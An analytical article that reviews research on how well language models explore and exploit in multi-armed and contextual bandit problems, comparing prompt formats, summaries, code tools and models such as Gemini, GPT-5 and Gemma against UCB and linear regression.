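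| Format | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Flash | Pro | Flash, contextual | Pro, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Summarized history | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Algorithm-guided support | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |

UCB won 90.6% of its comparisons on the plain bandits, and LinUCB, its contextual version, won 96.4% on the film problems.

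On plain bandits, the summary helped both Gemini models but halved Gemma 9B's win rate. Adding the exploration bonus brought no further gain on average, even though it spared the models the hardest arithmetic in UCB. It did help Pro on the five-arm problems, raising its win rate to 67.6% from 48.0% with the raw history, but Flash got worse on them.

A win rate depends on which opponents are in the comparison, so it can't show whether a model explored well. On the problems with 0-or-1 rewards, Nie and colleagues also recorded how often each player chose the best arm. After 1,000 rounds the share was 65.0% for UCB, 23.5% for Pro with the summary and 10.7% for Flash with the summary. Choosing at random would give 20% with five arms and 5% with 20 arms.

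Pro's share was low even though it sampled widely at first. It then almost stopped checking the arms it had set aside, even though it had often settled on the wrong one. After 100 rounds, its K·MinFrac was 0.79, close to UCB's 0.82. (Nie and colleagues label this measure MinFrac, but values that high are possible only after multiplying by the number of arms.) Multiplying the measure by the number of rounds shows that, between rounds 250 and 1,000, the number of tries of the least-used arm grew by about 26% under UCB but only 5% under Pro.

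Worked examples had mixed effects. Nie and colleagues placed five recorded runs of UCB before the model's own history in the prompt. With summarized histories, this raised Flash's win rate from 34.8% to 50.2% but lowered Pro's from 60.0% to 56.4%. On the film problems with algorithm-guided support, Flash rose from 46.4% to 60.7% and Pro fell from 64.3% to 25.0%. Nie and colleagues suspect that the examples disrupted the larger model's reasoning. A user couldn't have predicted the examples' effect on Pro from Flash's results.

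### Who is running the algorithm?

*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) divides a bandit algorithm into components, including the sampling strategy, which determines how to balance exploration against exploitation, and the action decision, which turns the current estimates into a choice. With algorithm-guided support, code carries out the whole sampling strategy. The model makes only the action decision, which a single line of code could also make.

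A model that added the two numbers correctly in every round and chose the arm with the highest sum would match UCB's results. Pro's best-arm share with this support was 23.9%, so it clearly did something else. This may be because the plain-bandit prompts Nie and colleagues print list the value and the bonus without an instruction to add them, or because they sampled the model's answers at temperature 1, which adds some randomness. Either way, the test measures how reliably the model finishes a calculation someone else set up, and it's weak evidence about whether the model can explore.

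The film problems make this clearer because they had by far the largest gains. LinUCB assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features of the context. For each film, a program estimates the weights by regression on past ratings, and the bonus is larger for users unlike those who have already rated that film. Nie and colleagues built the ratings to satisfy LinUCB's assumption by giving each user five numbers that describe their tastes and making the true rating a weighted sum of them. The program behind the support therefore used the correct form of model from the start. Flash went from winning no comparisons to winning 46.4%, but letting the program also make the final choice would have won 96.4%.

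The best argument for leaving the last step to a language model is that it might know something the program does not, such as which films lawyers tend to like, and so improve on UCB's choice. On these problems, the model's mistakes outweighed any benefit from such knowledge.

The ordinary summary leaves the model much more to do, because the model still has to decide how much to favor an arm that has been tried only a few times. That makes it a fairer test of exploration, but only when it is obvious how to write the summary.

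### When the history doesn't fit in a table

Recording a count and an average for each of five arms takes ten numbers. The total stays at ten even after a million rounds, and choosing which numbers to record is easy.

Now suppose there are 20 arms and 1,000 distinct contexts, and the best arm may differ from one context to another. A table with a cell for every pair has

$$20 \times 1{,}000 = 20{,}000$$

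cells, or 40,000 numbers. After 1,000 rounds at least 95% of the cells are empty, and most of the others hold a single result. Even 20,000 rounds spread over the cells at random would leave about 37% of them empty. At about 25 tries per cell, roughly enough for a gap of 0.2, the whole table takes 500,000 rounds. In many applications it's worse still, since a context such as a customer's message may never occur twice.

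The only way to learn faster is to pool results from similar contexts, and someone has to decide which contexts count as similar. Suppose two advertisements are shown to equal numbers of younger and older readers. The first gets a click from 80% of the younger readers and 20% of the older ones, and the second does the reverse. Pooled over all readers, both average 50%, so a model that sees only this summary can't expect a click rate above 50%. Splitting the summary by age makes 80% possible, while splitting it by region may not help at all.

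Nie and colleagues call a way of presenting the history sufficient if the best policy using it has the same long-run average regret as the best policy using the raw history. The pooled table is not sufficient, because its long-run regret is 0.3 per round higher even under the best policy. A sufficient presentation doesn't guarantee that a particular model will do well, because the definition only concerns the best policy.

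LinUCB does have a sufficient summary. With five features, each film needs five numbers for the rewards and 15 for the pattern of users who have rated it, so 30 films need 600 numbers. Nie and colleagues decided against showing the models something like this because such statistics are much harder for a language model to interpret than an average, so there are no contextual results for the summarized history. Their support instead compresses everything into two numbers per film, recalculated for each user, and by then the regression has done the learning. Code can also group similar contexts into clusters or show only the nearest past cases, but someone has to choose a measure of similarity for each.

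Conventional algorithms need this kind of design too. A person chose the features for LinUCB, so a language model shouldn't be faulted merely for needing help. But a language model can read a customer's message directly, and much of its appeal for these problems is that it might be able to judge which past cases are relevant. If a person makes that judgment first and puts the result in the prompt, the experiment can't show whether the model could have made it.

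### Showing only the successes

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) doesn't use summaries. It turns five text-classification datasets into contextual bandits. In one, Banking77, each context is a customer's question to a bank, and the arms are 77 categories of question. The model names a category and gets feedback only on whether it was right. The models answer without writing out any reasoning.

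The naive prompt, which lists every past question with the model's answer and whether it was correct, produced almost no learning. Removing the failed attempts fixed this. This may be partly because a wrong answer rules out only one of the 77 categories, while a correct answer identifies the right one. Most early attempts also fail. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B started at 6.2% accuracy, so about 15 of its first 16 attempts would have been wrong.

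With only successes in the prompt and a high temperature of 2, the models learned, but their accuracy sometimes collapsed without warning before recovering. Monea and colleagues then changed how they built the prompt:

1. A program stores every success.
2. For each new question, it includes each stored success with a probability of 10%, independently of the others.
3. The model answers at temperature 1, and the program stores the answer if it is correct.

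The random selection replaces some of the randomness that came from the high temperature, because a language model's answer tends to change with the examples in its prompt. This sensitivity is usually unwanted, but here it makes the model try different categories. Accuracy also rose more steadily on the three datasets with the most categories. Monea and colleagues suggest this is because each answer depends on a smaller and more varied set of examples.

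This method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Banking77 from 6.2% to 72.2%, measured on questions outside the training stream. Across the five datasets, the two methods that kept only successes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by 29 to 74 percentage points.

The control experiments make this the best positive evidence from any of the prompt changes. When Monea and colleagues removed the rewards from the prompt or inverted them, the gains nearly vanished, so the models weren't just getting used to the topic. In another test, they replaced the category names with meaningless numbered labels. Llama's accuracy on a dataset with 150 categories still rose from 0.8%, about chance, to 27.6%, but without rewards it did not improve. The models also generalized across contexts, which a plain bandit can't test, without being told which past questions resembled the new one.

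However, the method depends on reliable feedback. The correct category for a question doesn't change, so one success is enough to identify it. In a bandit with random rewards, discarding failures removes the information needed to calculate each arm's average. Suppose a good arm has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and a bad arm in 12 of 30. A prompt with only the successes would show twice as many for the bad arm. The random-selection method still learned when 10% of the rewards were wrong, but in a bandit with means of 0.6 and 0.4, even the best arm fails 40% of the time.

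Exploration here also comes from chance rather than a preference for untested options. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B did very well after seeing one correct example of each numbered label. When it had to discover the labels' meanings by itself, it made little progress because it rarely produced correct examples to learn from. Monea and colleagues regard learning from failures as an open problem and suggest explicit reasoning might help.

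### Letting code choose among the model's suggestions

Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, leave the history alone and change how the next action is selected. The model lists candidate actions, and a program scores each candidate $a$ by how probable the model finds its wording, with a small penalty if some words are much less probable than others. It then draws one candidate with probability

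$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{\lambda s_b}},$$

where $s_a$ is the score. When $\lambda$ is 0, all candidates are equally likely, and when it is large, the top candidate almost always wins. Raising the temperature, by contrast, adds randomness word by word, which may only rephrase the same action or produce an invalid one.

Gurjar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the hard five-armed bandit with a summarized history. They ran each language-model version 20 times, for 500 rounds.

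| Player | Regret | Suffix failures | Rounds on best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1% | 82% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% | 74% |
| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0% | 70% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% | 68% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 47% | 52% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% | 10% |

At temperature 0, these figures would match Llama choosing a single arm for all 500 rounds in each run and picking the best one in two of 20 runs. A summary alone isn't enough for a model of this size.

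DORA's improvement is large, but much of it comes from a timetable. In the bandit tests, code raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 40 according to

$$\lambda(t) = 40 \cdot \frac{e^{5t/T} - 1}{e^{5} - 1}.$$

Suppose the leading arm scores 0.8 and the other four score 0. The leader's probability is then 20% at the start, 30% a quarter of the way through, 74% at the halfway point and over 99.9% at three quarters. It averages about 66% over the run. If the leader were the best arm throughout, the timetable would produce a best-arm share close to the 70% that Gurjar and colleagues measured. The model ranks the arms, but the code controls when exploration stops, which requires knowing the number of rounds in advance.

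Gurjar and colleagues also tuned the settings on this same five-armed problem. With those settings, regret on a nine-armed problem was 45.9, barely below Greedy's 46.7 and well above UCB's 30.8.

The main tests of DORA used text adventure games, where the model types commands such as "open fridge" to find objects and complete tasks. The model decides when to explore and picks $\lambda$, while the program discards any action already tried in the same situation. Compared with simply asking for the next command, DORA raised the average score of the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small from 62% to 74% in TextWorld, a set of cooking games, and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 54% to 63% in ScienceWorld, a set of elementary science tasks. But in a faster variant of TextWorld, Llama 8B did worse with DORA (53%) than with ReAct (60%), a standard prompt that asks for a brief thought before each action.

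With the plain prompt, Llama 8B repeated an action in the same situation 612 times in TextWorld. Telling it to try something more exploratory when stuck had no visible benefit, as it then did so 663 times. With DORA, it did so 185 times and escaped from 19.5% of these loops within three steps, compared with under 1% for the other two prompts. A good part of this improvement probably comes from DORA's program for remembering and blocking old actions, though Gurjar and colleagues didn't test the blocking separately.

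The model's own ranking also mattered. When the program picked at random from the same kind of candidate list, Qwen2.5-7B scored 15% in TextWorld, compared with 45% for full DORA and 29% for the plain prompt. In a single test run, the same model scored 6% with the exploration timetable used for bandits, compared with 43% when it chose for itself when to explore. Most exploration in a bandit task needs to happen early, but a game player needs to explore whenever they get stuck. DORA also requires access to the model's word probabilities, which rules out most commercial models.

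### The same repairs on newer models

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) adapts the prompt that worked for GPT-4 to three more recent models. Its bandits have three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main results the rewards have no noise, so trying each arm once reveals the best one. The paper scales regret from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst. UCB scores 0.15 on this scale.

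With random strings as labels, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB exactly, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16, depending on the story. The fix therefore no longer requires a model as large as GPT-4, but it still isn't reliable. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 0.29 when the story mentioned a bandit problem and 0.47 when the story was about farming or clothes.

Misleading labels undid the improvement. When the worst arm was labeled "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest", Qwen3's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, even though the summary showed the true average of every arm it had tried. Gemini was much more robust, with regret of 0.17 to 0.27, but its regret reached 0.56 in the clothing story when the item descriptions favored the wrong item.

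Austin and colleagues tried adding a warning that labels may mislead, with and without the instruction "Make sure to explore". Both versions usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, but the size of the effect varied widely between models and stories. To choose the right prompt, a user would need to know whether the labels can be trusted, which is one of the things the model is supposed to learn by exploring. With only ten runs per condition, the smaller differences mean little, but a change from 0.16 to 0.79 is far too large to be noise.

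Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, included a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5. In their simplest test, a model repeatedly hands arithmetic questions to one of two partners, who answer correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt gives each partner's record and number of tries. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B all tended to settle on one partner within a few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. The loss was small, at most 5 correct answers per run, and 50 rounds are too few to tell these partners apart reliably. But UCB kept testing both partners and mostly ended up with the better one.

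They also compared two ways of choosing partners in larger groups. In one, a program applied LinUCB to features such as a partner's past success and how much its answer differed from the model's own. In the other, the models received the same information and were told to balance exploration and exploitation. When ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held a different part of the evidence for a question, the instructed models did worse than models that picked partners at random. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so this result may not apply to current ones. But in a mixed group answering science questions, GPT-5 chose Qwen2.5-7B as its partner in 294 of 297 interactions. It had consulted other partners at most three times, so it had almost no evidence for its choice, though Qwen2.5-7B may have been the best partner available.

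## Can a model pick the best action from data it already has?

A model can fail at a bandit problem because it misreads its past results, or because it reads them correctly and then explores badly. An ordinary bandit run mixes these faults. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tests exploitation and exploration separately. In the exploitation tests, the model sees a finished history and makes one choice, which should be the action that looks best on that history. No round follows, so exploring has no value and every question has a correct answer. The August 2026 version adds OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which reason at length before they answer.

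A component that picks the best action from given data is called an exploitation oracle, and several standard algorithms have a place for one. Explore-then-commit, for example, tries every arm a fixed number of times, asks the oracle for the best arm, and plays that arm for the rest of the run. Suppose two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.4 and 1,000 rounds remain. An oracle that picks the wrong arm 30% of the time loses

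$$0.3 \times 0.2 \times 1{,}000 = 60$$

in expected reward. UCB would suffer too, because it adds its bonus to an average, and a wrong average gives a wrong total. A model that misreads its data therefore can't explore well either. But a model that reads its data perfectly may still explore badly. Greedy would score 100% on the simplest of these tests, yet it often loses the best arm for good.

### Counting rewards in a plain bandit

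The simplest puzzles have five arms, presented as colored buttons or advertisements. One arm has a mean reward of $1/2 + \Delta/2$ and the other four have $1/2 - \Delta/2$, with $\Delta$ between 0 and 0.5. The history lists every arm's reward, 0 or 1, in each of $T$ rounds. The prompt tells the model to name the arm with the highest average reward so far, so a wrong answer means the model miscounted or compared the averages incorrectly.

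Difficulty depends on the empirical gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest averages in the history. If blue has 31 rewards in 50 rounds and green has 30, the gap is 0.02, and a single miscounted reward can hide the right answer. If blue has 35 and green has 20, the gap is 0.3 and a rough impression is enough. Harris and Slivkins measure the share of correct answers among all tasks up to a given gap $\epsilon$:

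$$\text{FracCorrect}(\epsilon, T) = \frac{\text{correct answers on tasks with gap} \le \epsilon}{\text{all tasks with gap} \le \epsilon}.$$

A small $\epsilon$ selects only the hardest tasks, and the largest $\epsilon$ includes every task. Each history length had 100 tasks, so the figures for the hardest tasks come from few cases.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did poorly, though GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5. As expected, they made more mistakes when the gap was small, but they also made more when the history was longer. A longer history makes the best arm easier for a statistical method to find, because going from 25 rounds to 100 halves the random error in each average. Asking the models to reason step by step helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made GPT-4 worse.

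Models have the same trouble with long records outside bandits. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) includes questions that require counting or comparing facts across many documents. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 92.6% with 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) of documents to 59.6% with 200,000. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) examines counting in the logs of software agents. Even when every relevant event was in the prompt, the model miscounted, usually too high, while a program's counts were almost exact.

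Miscounting partly explains why GPT-4 had trouble with raw histories in the experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. A table of counts and averages removes the need to count, so miscounting can't explain the failures that remained with the table. With only the table added to the basic prompt, GPT-4 almost always chose the arm with the highest average, so it was reading the averages correctly but still failed to explore.

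GPT-5-mini answered all the plain bandit puzzles correctly. Misreading a short list of rewards is therefore a fault of older models, and a current model that does badly on a five-armed bandit probably has some other problem.

### When the best arm depends on the context

Harris and Slivkins' contextual puzzles are harder because the model also has to generalize. Each context $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers between −1 and 1, which the prompt describes as numbers on a television screen. The expected reward of arm $a$ is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

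$$\mu(z, a) = \langle z, \theta_a \rangle + \gamma_a.$$

The weights $\theta_a$ and the constant $\gamma_a$ differ between arms. The prompt leaves out these values and the fact that the rule is linear. It contains $T$ past contexts, with a noisy reward for every arm in each, and the model has to choose an arm for a new context.

Suppose the screen shows one number, $z$, and the average reward is $0.5z$ for blue and $0.1 - 0.3z$ for green. When $z$ is 0.8, blue averages 0.40 and green −0.14. When $z$ is −0.5, blue averages −0.25 and green 0.25. The screen may never have shown exactly 0.8 before, so the model has to work out how reward changes with $z$ or look for rounds with similar numbers.

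The correct answer is the arm with the highest true expected reward, which can only be estimated from noisy data. Even an ideal method would sometimes be wrong, so a model's score means little without a baseline. Harris and Slivkins use linear regression as the baseline. For each arm, it finds the weights and constant that fit the past rewards with the smallest total squared error, then predicts the reward for the new context. This takes a few lines of code and runs in seconds at most on a laptop. Because the true rule is linear, regression is close to the best possible method here.

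GPT-4 was almost perfect on a two-armed puzzle with one number on the screen and 50 rounds, but did clearly worse on one with two numbers and 100 rounds. The second puzzle had both more numbers and a longer history, so it's unclear which change caused the decline. The GPT-5 models did better than the older ones, but no language model in the study matched the regression.

The absolute scores should be read with some caution because the published descriptions of the noise conflict. The study describes Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a variance of 1, but the sample prompt describes each reward as a random draw of 0 or 1. With a variance of 1, even a regression on 50 rounds would choose the wrong arm in about one in six of the smallest tasks, so GPT-4's near-perfect score suggests that those tasks were easier than described. The discrepancy matters less for comparisons within a puzzle, because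 the models and the regression were tested on the same problem.

### Letting a program choose what the model sees

A history of 4,000 rounds was too long for any model that Harris and Slivkins used in their first version, so they tried three ways to shorten it:

| Summary | What the prompt shows | 2 arms, 2 dimensions, 4,000 rounds (GPT-4) | 5 arms, 5 dimensions, 1,000 rounds (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
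| Nearest contexts | The past rounds whose contexts are closest to the new one | 80–90% | about 50% |
| Clusters | Groups of similar contexts, with each group's central context and each arm's average reward in it | 80–90% | barely above chance (20%) |
| Nearest clusters | The same, but only for the groups closest to the new context | 80–90% | about 60% |

The scores for the smaller puzzle come from answers without chain of thought. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to reason first, the scores fell to between 60% and 85%. On the larger puzzle, the two summaries that select nearby data did much better than the full history, but both scored far below the regression.

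Part of the drop occurs because the nearest contexts are farther away. Suppose the summary keeps the ten nearest contexts. Among 4,000 random contexts in two dimensions, these typically lie within about 0.06 of the new one, on a scale where each number runs from −1 to 1. Among 1,000 contexts in five dimensions, the ten nearest extend to a distance of about 0.6 or more, so even a perfect average of their rewards is a poor guide to the new context. Linear regression doesn't have this problem because it uses every round to estimate the same few weights, six per arm in this puzzle.

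The prompt also presents each cluster average as if it were an ordinary past round, so the model cannot distinguish an average over a hundred rounds from a single reward, which is much less reliable. A prompt that explained the averages might have worked better.

Once a program has found the nearest contexts, the model only has to average a few rewards for each arm and pick the arm with the highest average. This reduces the task to the plain bandit puzzle.

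Harris and Slivkins also adapted the film recommendations from Nie and colleagues' BanditBench into an exploitation test, with 200 rounds of history, 500 users and ratings from 0 to 5. The table shows the average rating of the films each model chose.

| What the prompt shows | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| 10 nearest contexts | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| 10 clusters | 2.45 | 2.59 |
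| 5 nearest of 40 clusters | 3.57 | 3.65 |

Linear regression scored 4.06. With the full history, GPT-5.2 did much better than the much smaller GPT-5-nano. With the nearest contexts, the difference disappeared, presumably because the program had already done the part of the task that GPT-5.2 did better. Both models did worse with the ten clusters, so a badly chosen summary can do more harm than good. The regression had an easy task because the ratings in this test contain no noise and come from an approximation that suits linear regression.

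### Giving GPT-4 a code interpreter

Since linear regression takes only a few lines of Python, one remedy is to let the model write and run the code. Harris and Slivkins gave GPT-4 a code interpreter on a numerical puzzle with 100 rounds of history, and it did better than GPT-5.2 did without one.

GPT-4 still did worse than the regression. It would have tied if it had run the regression correctly every time and followed the result, so it can't have done this reliably. The experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours. If it included the roughly 100 decisions that Harris and Slivkins take as typical, each decision cost about 70 cents and took almost four minutes.

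These figures are a poor guide to what a current system would cost, and the experiment left out the most promising combination, a strong reasoning model that can run code. Harris and Slivkins tested tools only with models that don't reason at length, because they considered reasoning models too slow or expensive for many practical uses. They didn't give GPT-5.2 an interpreter, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models. The finding that every language model did worse than linear regression therefore doesn't cover strong reasoning models with code tools.

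### A puzzle that linear regression gets wrong

Because the numerical puzzles arguably favor linear regression by design, Harris and Slivkins built a puzzle from words, with a rule that isn't linear. Each context describes a room, including the time of day, an animal, an item on a table, a tool, some food and the color of a button. The actions are to pet the animal, leave the room, use the tool, eat the food or press the button.

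Some of the rewards follow common sense. Petting a bear gives a reward of 0.01 on average, and a key gives 0.9 when there is a chest to open and no bear. The button's reward follows an arbitrary rule. When there is no bear, it is 0.9 if the button's color matches the time of day (green in the morning, yellow in the afternoon, orange in the evening, red at night) and 0.25 otherwise.

A linear regression can't represent the button's rule. At best it gives each color and each time of day its own effect and adds them up. If all combinations are equally common, every color matches a quarter of the time, so its average reward is

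$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.41.$$

The average is the same for every time of day, so the regression predicts about 0.41 for every combination. That is less than the 0.5 for leaving the room, so an agent that follows the regression would leave and miss the chance to earn 0.9. A language model could in principle detect the pattern, and it could predict without any data that petting a bear is a bad choice.

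The regression was right only 70% of the time, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did worse in every configuration, whether they were given the full history or any kind of summary. Three smaller models from other companies also did worse. This is the study's strongest evidence that the models interpret reward data poorly, because the regression relied on a wrong assumption and lacked useful knowledge that the models had. The prompt required an immediate answer with no explanation, which may have hurt GPT-4o, but GPT-5.2 can reason before it writes an answer.

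Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, compared numerical bandit algorithms with methods built on the older Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 in film recommendation. LinUCB, which uses linear regression, had the lowest regret when rewards were a linear function of numbers and under one of the non-linear reward rules. But when rewards depended on features extracted from text, a method in which the language model predicted every arm's reward had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. Code handled the exploration in that method, so the gain came from the model's predictions.

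Language models didn't have an advantage on every text task. On datasets where the task was to sort customer questions into categories, Berdica and colleagues turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gave it to an ordinary bandit algorithm. The algorithm matched or beat the language models at a fraction of the cost.

### Language models can fit data in other settings

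Although language models lost to linear regression here, they have done well at regression in other studies. Vacareanu and colleagues found in 2024 that language models can equal or outperform traditional regression methods when given suitable examples, according to *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026). In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models with 8 to 32 billion parameters saw examples of an unfamiliar function's inputs and outputs and predicted its value at new points. For functions with up to four inputs, their errors were generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression, a flexible method that estimates both a value and its uncertainty at every point.

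*Variable names provide priors* (2026) shows that language models have an advantage when there are few examples. It compares five language models with three conventional machine learning methods on 20 scientific datasets, using the variables' real names. With only five examples, the typical language model was more accurate than the typical conventional method on 19 of the 20 datasets. With 100 examples, each was more accurate on ten. The names let a model use what it learned about the subject in training, which helps less as the data accumulate.

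Harris and Slivkins' numerical puzzles offer almost none of this advantage. The numbers have no meaning outside the puzzle, and the histories run from 50 to 4,000 rounds. Choosing an arm can also be harder than predicting its value. If two arms are worth 0.50 and 0.45, predictions that are each off by 0.03 can reverse their order, even though most tests of prediction would count them as very accurate.

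### Newer models that can run their own code

Later in 2026, two studies let much stronger models write and run Python while searching for good designs. The models also decided what to try next, so the studies test more than exploitation.

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested optimization in five areas: mathematical functions, machine learning settings, databases, chip layout and molecules. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash either proposed each candidate directly from the history or worked as an agent that could run code first. The agent scored higher in all five areas, by 30% on average, and beat the best numerical optimizer in four of them. In a separate comparison with one task per area, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than a standard Gaussian-process optimizer on all five tasks, though only barely on chip layout.

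In one chip-layout run, the agent fitted a linear model to the layouts it had already tested, used the pattern to design a new one, and kept refining it. Its best score rose from 0.551 to 0.664 within four tests. The agent seems to have benefited more from writing its own code than from using ready-made tools. When Chen, Tan and colleagues added a full set of Gaussian-process tools, the average score across eight tasks fell from 0.589 to 0.538.

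Part of the agent's success came from prior knowledge. When the researchers hid the meaning of the task and its variables, the average score on six realistic tasks fell from 0.595 to 0.465. Their setup also gives the agent the exact value of each candidate, whereas a bandit's rewards are noisy.

Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design*, tested an agent on 24 simulated tasks. In each task, the agent had 20 tests to find a mixture of plant ingredients that matched the nutrients of an animal product, and it received a noisy score after each test. The study compared the agent with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses its predictions and uncertainty to choose the next test. Bayesian optimization started from the same first recipe as the agent and adjusted only the amounts of the ingredients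 in it. A lower distance means a closer nutrient match.

| Agent with Python | Runs that fitted any model to the data | Agent's final distance | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 24 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 24 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24 of 24 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Claude wrote code in every run, but only to tabulate its results. It tended to misread the data by fixing on the recipe with the luckiest score and then testing small variations of it. If all 20 recipes were equally good, noise alone would make the highest-scoring one look about 0.28 better than it was, which is large compared with the differences in the table. Fitting a model reduces this error because it pools the results of similar recipes.

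Fitting a model wasn't enough either. Gemini fitted one in every run, but with improvised methods, and its final result was worse than when it had no tools. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only agent to match Bayesian optimization, and it did so mostly without code. It rarely used statistical models, though it specified them well when it did. Typically, it fitted one late in the run, tested a single recipe from it, and went back to proposing recipes directly.

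Noise accounted for much of the gap with Bayesian optimization. In a version with 30 tests and no Python, GPT-6.1 Sol matched Bayesian optimization when scores were exact (0.31 against 0.32) but fell behind when they were noisy (0.56 against 0.47). In a similar experiment, neither Claude nor GPT-6.1 Sol improved when told the exact size of the noise.

Across all versions of the prompt, 100 of 168 runs with Python fitted no model. Adding a sentence saying that measurements were noisy and expensive changed this only modestly. Thomas and colleagues also told GPT-6.1 Sol that BoTorch, a standard library for Bayesian optimization, was installed. More of its runs then used code, but none loaded BoTorch.

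## Why do models choose badly when they have the information they need?

GPT-4 could read a table of averages correctly and still fail to explore, so misreading can't be the only reason models choose badly. The table in this section lists the main explanations researchers have offered, each with a change that should affect the model's choices if the explanation is right.

| Explanation | How the bad choice comes about | What should make a difference |
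|---|---|---|
| Greediness | The model settles on the best option it has tried so far | Making it try every option |
| Copying | It repeats the action that appears most often in its prompt | Changing how often each action appears |
| A gap between knowing and doing | It works out the right action and then takes another | Letting a program act on what the model worked out |
| The meaning of words | The names of the options or the form of the rewards suggest which option is good | Changing the words but not the problem |
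| Haste | It commits to a choice before it has used all its information | More reasoning before the answer |

Researchers have tried all five changes. Some of the explanations rest on correlations, such as a link between a model's choices and a pattern of activity inside it. Such correlations are weaker evidence because the pattern may not cause the choices.

### Greediness and copying

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandits with 10 or 20 arms. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt listed the raw history of choices and rewards. When asked to reason before choosing among 10 arms, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models tried hardly any new arms after the first ten rounds and favored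 the best arm they had found.

A model loses little reward just by leaving a few arms untried. Each arm's mean was a random number between 0 and 1, and the best of $n$ such numbers averages $n/(n+1)$. That is 0.91 for ten arms and 0.86 for six, so a model that tried six arms and always picked the best of them would lose about 0.05 per round. Settling early is riskier. At the medium noise level, the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of the means, so one or two good rewards are very weak evidence that an arm is good.

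Schmied and colleagues tested the greediness explanation by making the models try every arm once at the start. This improved performance more than any other exploration method they tested, including occasional random choices and a summary of the history, and it brought the 27B model's performance close to UCB's. The result is good evidence that the models explored too little in the opening rounds, but weaker evidence about later rounds, because only 40 remained, too few for Greedy's permanent mistakes to add much regret. With 20 arms, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short runs.

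The tendency isn't limited to small models. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5 also settled on one of two partners within a few rounds, although they did not isolate the cause. But making poor use of what a model has found can be a larger problem than exploring too little. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides regret into the reward a model loses by not finding good options and the reward it loses by not making the best use of what it found. Mistral Large was one of only three models that explored better than random choice, yet poor use of what it had found accounted for 62% or 75% of its regret, depending on the version of the test.

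A cruder fault is copying the action that appears most often in the history. Schmied and colleagues tested for this by generating short random histories with ten arms and repeating the last action up to 100 times. Counting only cases in which another arm had a better average, the 2B model picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time and the 27B model 14%. Because the researchers controlled the number of repetitions, the experiment shows that repetition itself affects the small model's choices. They suspect that copying comes from training on text, but did not test this directly. The 27B model, released in 2024, already seldom copied, so copying is unlikely to explain the failures of much stronger current models.

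### Knowing and doing

Schmied and colleagues also tested whether a model acts on its own calculations. They told Gemma 2 27B to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's UCB value, and choose accordingly. They ran the test on 64 bandits for 50 rounds each and allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, eight times their usual limit.

A calculation counted as correct if the button with the highest value in the model's answer also had the highest true UCB value, even if the values were wrong. An action counted as optimal if it was the button with the highest true value, and as greedy if it was only the best of the buttons tried so far.

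By this standard, 87% of the calculations were correct. Yet even after a correct calculation, the model chose the greedy action 58% of the time and the optimal one only 21% of the time. (Elsewhere in the paper the share of correct calculations is 89% and the share of greedy actions 64%, but the conclusion is the same.)

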